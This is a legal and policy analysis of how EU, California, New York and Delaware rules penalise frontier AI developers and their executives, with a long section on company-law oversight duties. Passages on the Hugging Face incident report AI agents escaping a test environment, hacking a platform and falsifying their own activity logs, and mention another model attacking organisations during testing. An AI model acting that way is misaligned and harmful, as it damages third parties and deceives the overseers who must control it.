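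The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026. It can also test a model, either itself or through outside experts, and ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

Losing access to the EU market could cost a company more than the fine. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU. Withdrawing all its models there for two months would cost it about €670 million in sales, while the maximum fine would be €600 million. The power to restrict a model is also the only one in these rules that lets an outsider overrule a chief executive. The Commission will mostly use it after a launch, because a provider needs no approval to put a model on sale.

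The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals, so the Commission could fine a lone developer who put a powerful model on the market in their own name. When a company puts the model on the market, the company is the provider, and the Commission can't fine its chief executive, even with clear evidence that the chief executive made the decision.

### What the states can do

California's SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. SB 53 sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers that breach the few duties they have.

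A court would probably not treat a founder as a developer under SB 53, even one who controls the company and ordered the training run. In ordinary language the company trains the model, and the Legislature could easily have mentioned officers if it had wanted to penalise them. An Attorney General might still argue that such a founder is a developer, because SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a large enough model and counts anyone who controls a company as one of its affiliates.

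From January 2027, New York's amended RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original version set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. Here too, the Attorney General must sue to obtain a penalty, which falls on the developer.

Illinois also places its duties on developers rather than named people. Until 2028, it can't penalise a company for breaking its own framework or skipping the outside audit.

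An executive who ordered a breach of SB 53 would face no penalty under SB 53, but one who dismissed an evaluator for reporting the breach to the state could in theory go to jail. California's general whistleblower law forbids retaliation by an employer or "any person acting on behalf of the employer". The Labor Code makes a violation a misdemeanour, for which an individual can face up to a year in jail, though prosecutions seem to be rare.

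### How large are the penalties?

The table compares the maximum penalties for the smallest company that counts as a large developer in California, with revenue of about $500 million, and for a company with revenue of $20 billion. For simplicity, it treats a dollar and a euro as equal.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue of 500 million | Share of revenue of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% (15 million) | 3% (600 million) |
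| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |

The larger company takes in enough revenue to cover a $1 million California penalty in about 26 minutes, and the smaller company does so in about 18 hours. The larger company would need 11 days to cover the maximum EU fine, which is 600 times as large. California's capped penalty is therefore smallest, relative to revenue, for the richest developers, which are also the most likely to train the most dangerous models.

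The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, since above that 3% of turnover is larger. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million and a very capable model could be fined up to 30% of its turnover.

Suppose releasing a model a month early would bring the larger company an extra 50 million. Even after paying one California penalty, it would still be 49 million better off. Under EU law, the early release would stop being worthwhile once the chance of a maximum fine rose above about 8%. Most fines will probably be well below the maximum, so in practice the chance of being fined would have to be higher to outweigh the gain.

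The total penalty in California depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. If a company skipped a test its framework required and then used the model for 100 days, the state might treat that as one violation or 100. Even for 100 violations, the total would be $100 million, a sixth of the EU maximum.

California once considered larger penalties. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost a company up to 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power in training, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53's cap, by contrast, does not rise with the size of the model.

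### The first allegation under SB 53

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework required safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before it deployed the model.

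OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

This dispute shows a weakness in penalising companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it when it had to be applied and published that interpretation with the product. A court could still adopt the Midas Project's reading. But an Attorney General has little reason to spend years suing over an ambiguous sentence when the penalty would be at most $1 million, or a few million if the court counted several violations.

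The allegation does not appear to have led to a penalty. In July, after the incident that later prompted California's lawsuit, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards, this time for models it used on a large scale inside the company. By then OpenAI's legal document under SB 53 was the Frontier Governance Framework rather than the Preparedness Framework, and this change would make a similar allegation harder to bring today.

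At a legislative hearing in August, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### A hack that companies did not have to report

In July 2026, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

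The threshold for reporting an incident under SB 53 is high. According to Fortune (2026), companies generally have 15 days to report an incident in which unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it leads to injury or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody. One category of incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

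The state could have read that category more broadly. Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, and the exclusion arguably did not apply because OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, not deception. The state's stronger argument is probably that the agents were trying to do well on a test, so their deception did not show a materially higher risk of mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. That is debatable, given the harm the same abilities might cause to a hospital or a power grid.

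Even if the hack had been reportable, SB 53 would have penalised only a failure to report it. To penalise OpenAI for the hack itself, California would have had to show that the company broke its own framework or misled the public. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill, but after the hack the company called for a law that went beyond reporting.

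### California's case against OpenAI

When California sued, it relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance (a danger or disturbance to the community at large). It does not cite SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, and a breach of another statute can count as unlawful.

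The complaint overlaps with SB 53 in substance. It accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies" and of misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. But under the Unfair Competition Law, the state does not have to show that the policies were part of a legally required framework or that the misleading statements concerned a catastrophic risk.

The older law might also be more expensive for the company. It allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum for 400 violations equals the maximum for one under SB 53. California courts have often counted violations by the number of people a company misled. If a judge counted one for each of a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The judge would have to consider the company's conduct and assets, however, and could choose a much smaller sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up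 any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Giving up profits would deter a company more reliably than a fixed fine because it removes the profit motive.

The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the OpenAI Foundation and "Does 1-100", a standard placeholder for people or companies the state may add later. The Foundation is a nonprofit that was supposed to oversee management, and its board has a safety committee with the power to reverse a release. Bonta could have named executives too, since the Unfair Competition Law applies to "any person", but he named neither them nor the Foundation's directors.

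In the introduction to its complaint, the state blames the attack on "OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight, and calls it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The state says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In the introduction, the state attributes all this to the company and does not say which executive made the decision or saw the signs.

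Blaming a company's culture makes sense in a case against the company, because the state can win without proving who knew what. It would not be enough in a case against an individual, and the evidence for such a case may also be hard to get. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the hack with OpenAI's permission, agreed not to examine how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI obstructed its inquiry by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. This material is unlikely to show whether anyone warned the chief executive.

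OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the hack and to its stronger safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models. The complaint therefore has some basis, but it is a weak defence because other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's tests safe or its statements accurate. Bot Mutiny found no report of a ruling as of 17 November.

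If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which might affect executives more than a fine on the company would. An order against a company generally also binds officers who know about it, and a judge can fine or briefly jail an officer for contempt if they deliberately disobey it. A lawsuit that names no executive could therefore still create a personal duty for one, but that duty would cover only what the executive did after the state won.

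Other authorities are investigating too. In an August letter, State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that they intended to take "decisive action" to protect their citizens. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents under a state law on deceptive trade practices. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over possible dangers to consumers' digital security.

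### Does EU law cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission may soon open the first formal cases under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. They would concern the Hugging Face attack and a case in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent both companies requests for information and is assessing their replies.

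The AI Office sent those requests because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays press reports. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A company that misleads the Commission in reply to a formal request can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks its main duties.

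Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. If this exemption covers them, the Commission can't fine either company for them.

The Commission has two possible answers. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI's test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had a continuing duty to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and a later test probably would not suspend that duty.

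Another argument is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it poorly describes an accidental escape. The Commission's case therefore looks fairly strong for models already on the market and weak for those that only the company's own staff had used.

The outcome affects how much freedom executives have before a launch. Companies often test experimental models with fewer safeguards than the models they release to customers have, and California says OpenAI did so deliberately. If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission's fines and its power to restrict models apply only once a product goes on sale. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to determining that the risks are acceptable before they use a model internally, but the fines depend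 on the Act, and a voluntary code can't extend what the Act covers.

### Has any executive faced a personal consequence?

No director or officer appears to have paid a penalty under the frontier AI rules, which provide almost no way to penalise individuals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been sued personally, but over harm from ChatGPT and under general law.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state also accuses Altman of ignoring warnings. PPC Land (2026) reports that the claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is seeking damages, the surrender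 of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation from Altman and five OpenAI entities.

Private plaintiffs had taken the same approach earlier. In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven lawsuits in California against OpenAI and Altman on behalf of teenagers and adults (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. Some of the claims are for wrongful death.

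These cases challenge a release that went ahead despite internal warnings, the kind of decision that the frontier AI rules leave to the company. Altman can be a defendant because an officer who personally takes part in a deception or another civil wrong can usually be held liable alongside the company. Florida and the private plaintiffs would still have to prove what he knew and did, and none of these cases appears to have ended in a penalty against him.

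General law works less well for catastrophic risks. A wrongful death claim requires a death, and a negligence claim normally requires an injury. If a chief executive released a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but nobody had yet used it that way, there would be no injured person to bring such a claim. A state could still sue over a public nuisance or a misleading statement, as California has done, but an executive who had said little in public would be harder to sue.

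On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX entities to try to prevent harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders to show that they knew the dangers. It cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly. The groups didn't sue either man, and they want a court order rather than money, since private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law.

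## What does company law add to the duties of directors and officers?

Penalties under the AI laws fall almost entirely on companies, but company law applies to directors and officers personally. They owe their company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty and a duty of care, which includes informing themselves before they make decisions. A court can order them to pay damages for a breach. The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets these duties, wherever its offices are. OpenAI has its headquarters in California but is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties.

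### Why courts rarely second-guess a release

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. Courts defer because judges have no special skill in business and see a decision only after its results are known. A second reason is that if directors had to pay for every failure, they would avoid risks that shareholders, who can spread their money over many companies, want them to take. This second reason is weaker for catastrophic risks, because most of the people who would suffer are not shareholders.

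A shareholder can rebut the presumption by showing that the directors had a personal stake in the decision, were grossly careless in informing themselves or acted in bad faith. Shareholders can seldom show any of these about a release decision. Suppose a board reads the safety team's findings, hears the head of safety argue for a delay, asks questions for an afternoon and votes to release. If the model then enables a cyberattack that costs the company billions, the directors will almost certainly not have to pay.

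A chief executive's large shareholding does not normally count as a personal stake, because other shareholders gain and lose in the same way, but owning part of a business that the company contracts with can. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which chief executive Sam Altman and two colleagues held equity. A court might examine such a contract more closely than a decision to release a dangerous model.

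Most large Delaware companies also use their certificates of incorporation to free directors from damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. Since 2022 they have been able to do the same for senior officers, except for claims brought by the company or on its behalf. They cannot free directors or officers from damages for disloyalty or bad faith.

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, including bad ones. It does not cover directors who never looked at a danger, because they made no decision about it. Delaware's oversight duty applies to them.

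### From Caremark to McDonald's

The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after illegally paying doctors to refer patients. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the claims against them were weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for informing them about its compliance with the law. He also warned that such a claim was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats that phrase as still true.

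*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) arose after the bank AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions by customers who were running a fraud. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's test and made it part of the duty of loyalty, so a company's certificate of incorporation cannot waive it. Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. AmSouth's directors won because the bank's reporting system was reasonable, even though it had failed.

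For over a decade, few plaintiffs met this test. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations, but no system required them to report on food safety. The court held that reporting at management's discretion was not enough for a matter "essential and mission critical" to the company, according to JD Supra. Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty also covers privately held AI companies.

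The Boeing case followed in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring aircraft safety, and that it treated the first crash as a public relations problem rather than a warning. The court let both claims proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, extended the duty of oversight to officers. The defendant, David Fairhurst, was the chief people officer of McDonald's, and his job included providing a "safe and respectful workplace", as McCarter & English note. The court refused to dismiss a claim that he had ignored warnings about misconduct at work (Micheletti, 2023, *The Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers, Like Directors, Owe a Duty*). The opinion, *In re McDonald's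 Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), rests partly on the fact that boards depend on officers for timely information. Most officers owe this duty only within their own area, but a chief executive owes it across the whole company.

Five weeks later the same court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings, and criticism of their response did not establish bad faith. Lawyers disagree about how much the duty has grown. Cadwalader says the courts have revived it after it lay dormant, while Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* (2023) presents the March ruling as proof that the standard remains strict. Both descriptions are fair, because courts now let more of these claims past the first stage when a board had no process for its central risk, but a board that has a process and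 uses it remains very hard to sue successfully.

### How AI laws could strengthen the duty

Delaware judges readily apply the oversight duty to legal compliance but are reluctant to apply it to business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most claims against Citigroup's directors, including one that they had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. In 2022 it dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months, but they did not show that the company had broken any law, and the judge found no bad faith.

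Before 2026, a suit over a dangerous AI model might have failed for similar reasons. California's SB 53 now requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so a promise in that framework to test for biological dangers before each release becomes a legal obligation about the company's main product. Directors could hardly call that obligation peripheral, because an AI company depends on its models as much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream.

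California's fine may be far smaller than the profit from an early release, but under Delaware law a director or officer who knowingly makes the company break the law breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the company profits. The business judgment rule does not protect that choice, and the company's certificate of incorporation cannot excuse it. A chief executive who orders a breach of the framework could therefore be liable for the company's resulting losses.

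SB 53's quarterly reports to officers and directors about staff warnings could make it harder to sue a board for having no reporting system. Directors can point to the reports as a system that does not depend on management's discretion, which Blue Bell lacked. But the reports could also make it easier to sue a board for ignoring a warning, because directors who received it can't later deny knowing about it.

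For example, an evaluator might report in March that the company has stopped running a test its framework requires. The directors receive the report in April, along with management's answer that the test was slowing releases. If they ask for the test to resume and follow up in July, they are almost certainly safe from liability. If they do nothing in April, and still do nothing when a second report arrives in July, a court could infer that they consciously ignored a violation of law. The chief executive who stopped the test would be in a worse position for having caused the violation.

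The reports cover only staff complaints, so a board that relied on them would see no test results unless someone complained. *Marchand* suggests that relying on the reports is not enough. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) notes that leaving compliance entirely to management may itself be a failure of oversight. A careful board would therefore ask for the test results before each release, although SB 53 does not require this.

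If a head of safety learns that the company is breaking its framework, the officers' duty gives them a legal reason to tell the board, even if the chief executive would prefer silence. The duty doesn't give them the power to stop a release, but it makes keeping quiet riskier for them.

All this depends on what the developer's framework promises. SB 53 does not ban dangerous releases, so a release that complies with a vague framework breaks no law, and a shareholder who sued over it would be in much the same position as the SolarWinds plaintiffs. But directors could not rely on legal compliance alone. When Blue Bell argued that it had met food safety regulations, the court replied that this did not show its board had monitored safety.

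### What a shareholder would have to prove

The main obstacle for plaintiffs is proving bad faith. According to Goodwin (2019), they must show that directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignored red flags. Suppose a board receives an alarming report about a model, commissions a review from a friendly consultant and accepts a weak answer. The public might consider that reckless, but a court would probably find that the board had responded. Directors are much more likely to be held liable under this duty for inaction than for poor judgment, and a decision to release a model after discussing its dangers is usually a matter of judgment.

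Another problem is that shareholders normally sue after a disaster, when the company has suffered a loss that a court can measure. The ice cream and aircraft cases both followed deaths. As with negligence claims, if a model is dangerous but nobody has misused it yet, shareholders may have no loss to claim. A shareholder could in theory ask a court to stop a continuing violation of law, but would first have to find out about it.

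The money also goes to the company, because in these derivative suits a shareholder enforces a claim that belongs to the company. Boeing therefore received the settlement over the crashes, and the passengers' families had to sue separately. If an AI model caused $100 billion of damage to other people, the directors could owe the company for what it lost, but would owe nothing under this duty to the people harmed. If the disaster bankrupted the company, victims might benefit indirectly as creditors, because the official managing the bankruptcy could sue the directors to recover money for all the creditors. Insurance and the directors' own wealth would cover only a tiny part of such a loss.

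Before suing, a shareholder must usually ask the board to bring the claim itself. A court excuses this step only if at least half of the directors could not judge the request impartially, for example because they face a serious risk of liability. This rule makes it harder to sue officers. If only the chief executive has breached the duty, an impartial board may decide not to sue, and the business judgment rule generally protects that decision too.

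Delaware's March 2025 amendments made it harder for shareholders to get evidence for a suit. Shareholders can inspect company records before suing, and had previously used this right to obtain emails as well as minutes. The amendments limit most requests to formal documents, such as minutes and the materials a board received in connection with its actions. A quarterly SB 53 report might qualify if the board acted on it. If the board took no action, the company could argue that the report falls outside this limit, so directors who ignored a report would have a better argument for withholding it than directors who acted on it. A court can still order further disclosure if a shareholder shows a compelling need and strong evidence that the document is essential.

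The other main part of the amendments makes it easier for companies to protect deals with controlling shareholders and conflicted directors from challenge. This matters less for releases, because selling a model to the public is not such a deal.

From 2028, Illinois's audits could supply some of the missing evidence. If an auditor publicly reports that a developer departed from its framework, shareholders will know what to investigate, and directors will struggle to claim they had no warning.

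### Founders, public benefit corporations and other states

These duties also bind a controlling founder, and one who is also chief executive owes an officer's duty of oversight. Founder control can help plaintiffs at the start of a case, because directors who owe their seats or careers to the founder may not be impartial. In *Marchand* the court found that one director's personal and business ties undermined his independence. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders of Meta settled for $190 million a suit that accused them of letting the company violate a federal privacy order. The case shows that a founder's votes do not prevent a suit based on a specific legal obligation, but the settlement came about seven years after the privacy scandal.

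Public benefit corporations are for-profit companies whose certificates of incorporation also name a public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated purpose. This duty makes it easier to justify delaying a profitable model for the public's sake, but it does not compel a delay, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision about that balance that a person of ordinary sound judgment could approve.

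Only shareholders can enforce this balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, if that is less. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% share was worth $130 billion when OpenAI restructured, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). At that valuation, a 2% stake would have cost $10 billion. Ordinary oversight claims have no minimum shareholding, so a small shareholder who wanted to challenge a model's release would do better to argue that the company had broken a law.

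Nevada protects directors and officers more than Delaware does. Unless the company chooses otherwise, directors and officers pay damages only if their breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, so directors who never asked about safety might escape liability. Elon Musk founded xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but the company had dropped that status by May 2024.

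Texas adopted a similar standard in May 2025 for listed companies and others that opt in. Texas also lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion. SpaceX, which advocacy groups sued over AI risks in November 2026, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

In both states, a "knowing violation of law" is one of the few remaining grounds for personal liability. A chief executive who deliberately breaks a framework that SB 53 makes binding could be committing such a violation, so the frontier AI laws may matter more to a plaintiff there than in Delaware.

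### The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI's directors face stricter rules because the company began as a charity. Founded as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, it proposed a restructuring in 2024 that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation.

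Both attorneys general attached conditions in October 2025. Delaware's are in a statement that it would not object to the restructuring. California's are in a signed contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee several kinds of authority:

- It oversees the whole group's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models.
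- It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, under a separate contract between the company and the Foundation.
- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

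The approval right goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lets the committee reverse a decision management has already made. If the contract covers every major release, the chief executive needs the committee's consent before each one. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions relate to "safety and security".

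The company's certificate also contains a rule that ordinary public benefit corporations don't have. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. A director who voted to release a dangerous model to avoid losing customers to a competitor would break this rule. But directors could still vote for an early release if they sincerely believed it would help humanity, because the mission is broader than safety. The rule names the board and the committee but not executives, so it might not apply if Altman approved a release as chief executive and the board never considered it. The committee's approval right could still apply.

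Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the agreements were signed, a critic, Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Given Kolter's testimony, "illusory" is too strong, but the testimony does not show how the committee would fare if Altman refused a request.

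The committee's independence is limited. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. One of the other two is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose appointment in September 2026 met a deadline in the agreements. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. An outspoken member can make the committee harder to ignore. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about OpenAI's earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

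### How the states can enforce the agreements

The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under it. Bonta could ask the court to order OpenAI to respect a decision by the committee. Unlike a shareholder, he would not have to prove bad faith or wait for the company to lose money. But the agreement sets no fines, and it imposes duties on the organisation rather than on named executives. Both states could also use their general powers over charities to pursue Foundation directors who neglected their duties.

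Enforcement depends on the attorneys general knowing what happens inside OpenAI. Senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that Jennings's office would monitor the company on the same schedule. The Foundation must also give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not have to report each time the committee objects to a model.

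*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General sued under consumer and nuisance law, so that lawsuit may never test the agreement.

These agreements bind only OpenAI, but they specify which body can stop a release and place that body outside the business that sells the model. SB 53 covers every large developer and lets each one choose who decides. The states could demand these terms because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure a charity. They had no similar leverage over Google, Meta or Anthropic, which did not start as charities, so another attorney general could not simply impose the same terms on those companies.

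Critics disagree with the attorneys general about how much the public gained. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain said the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original plan. The coalition now wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive a stock market listing, which the company reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board may give up. California would get 21 days' notice of a change of control, enough time to go to court, but the agreement does not expressly give the state a veto.

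## How do banking, platform and securities rules bind senior managers?

Under company law, directors and officers mostly pay only after a loss, and only if a shareholder can prove bad faith. Lawmakers have gone further for banks, large online platforms, critical infrastructure and listed companies, with rules that settle in advance which senior people answer for a risk. Some of these rules also protect a risk officer from the chief executive or let the state punish individuals. The rules cover bad loans, illegal content, cyberattacks and false accounts rather than dangerous AI models, but some of the EU Code's vocabulary comes from them.

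### The head of risk at a European bank

The 2013 banking directive's title on *Prudential Supervision* requires every significant bank to have a risk committee. Committee members must belong to the bank's management body, hold no executive post at the bank and know enough to understand the bank's risk strategy. The chief executive therefore cannot sit on the committee. The Code's safe harbour also calls for a committee of the supervisory function, but does not expressly bar the chief executive from it.

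The committee mainly advises the management body on how much risk to take and helps it oversee the senior managers who carry out the strategy, but the management body "shall retain overall responsibility for risks". Unless the bank gives it more power, the committee cannot block a loan or a new product. It does decide what risk information it receives, in what form and how often. With a similar right, directors of an AI company could demand the test results for every model before its release, even if management did not want to share them.

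The directive also protects the head of risk, who must be an independent senior manager with direct access to the supervisory side of the management body. The bank may not remove this person without the prior approval of the supervisory side, which also oversees the chief executive. This makes it harder for a chief executive to force out the head of risk, but a friendly supervisory board may agree to the removal, and the chief executive may apply pressure in other ways, such as by reducing that person's bonus.

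A 2024 directive, in the text published by the Council of the EU, gives the heads of compliance and internal audit the same protection. All three control functions must be independent of the bank's executives and able to report directly to the supervisory side, but the Code's monitoring officer may report to the chief executive. The 2024 directive also bars the chief executive from chairing the supervisory side, which the 2013 version allowed if the bank's regulator agreed.

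Member states had to apply most of these changes from 11 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A directive takes effect through national laws, and Slaughter and May's *CRD VI explained* (2026) noted that some countries had not finished writing theirs.

Neither directive clearly gives the head of risk a veto. The 2024 text comes closest, requiring the risk function to take an active part in all material decisions on risk management and to have "control over the effective implementation of the risk strategy". This probably describes the function's work, since the management body keeps overall responsibility, but a lawyer could argue that it includes a right to halt a decision that departs from the strategy. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on governance treat a veto as optional. A bank that gives its head of risk a veto over decisions made below the management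 body should define what it covers and how managers can appeal.

### Who may run a bank, and what they can lose

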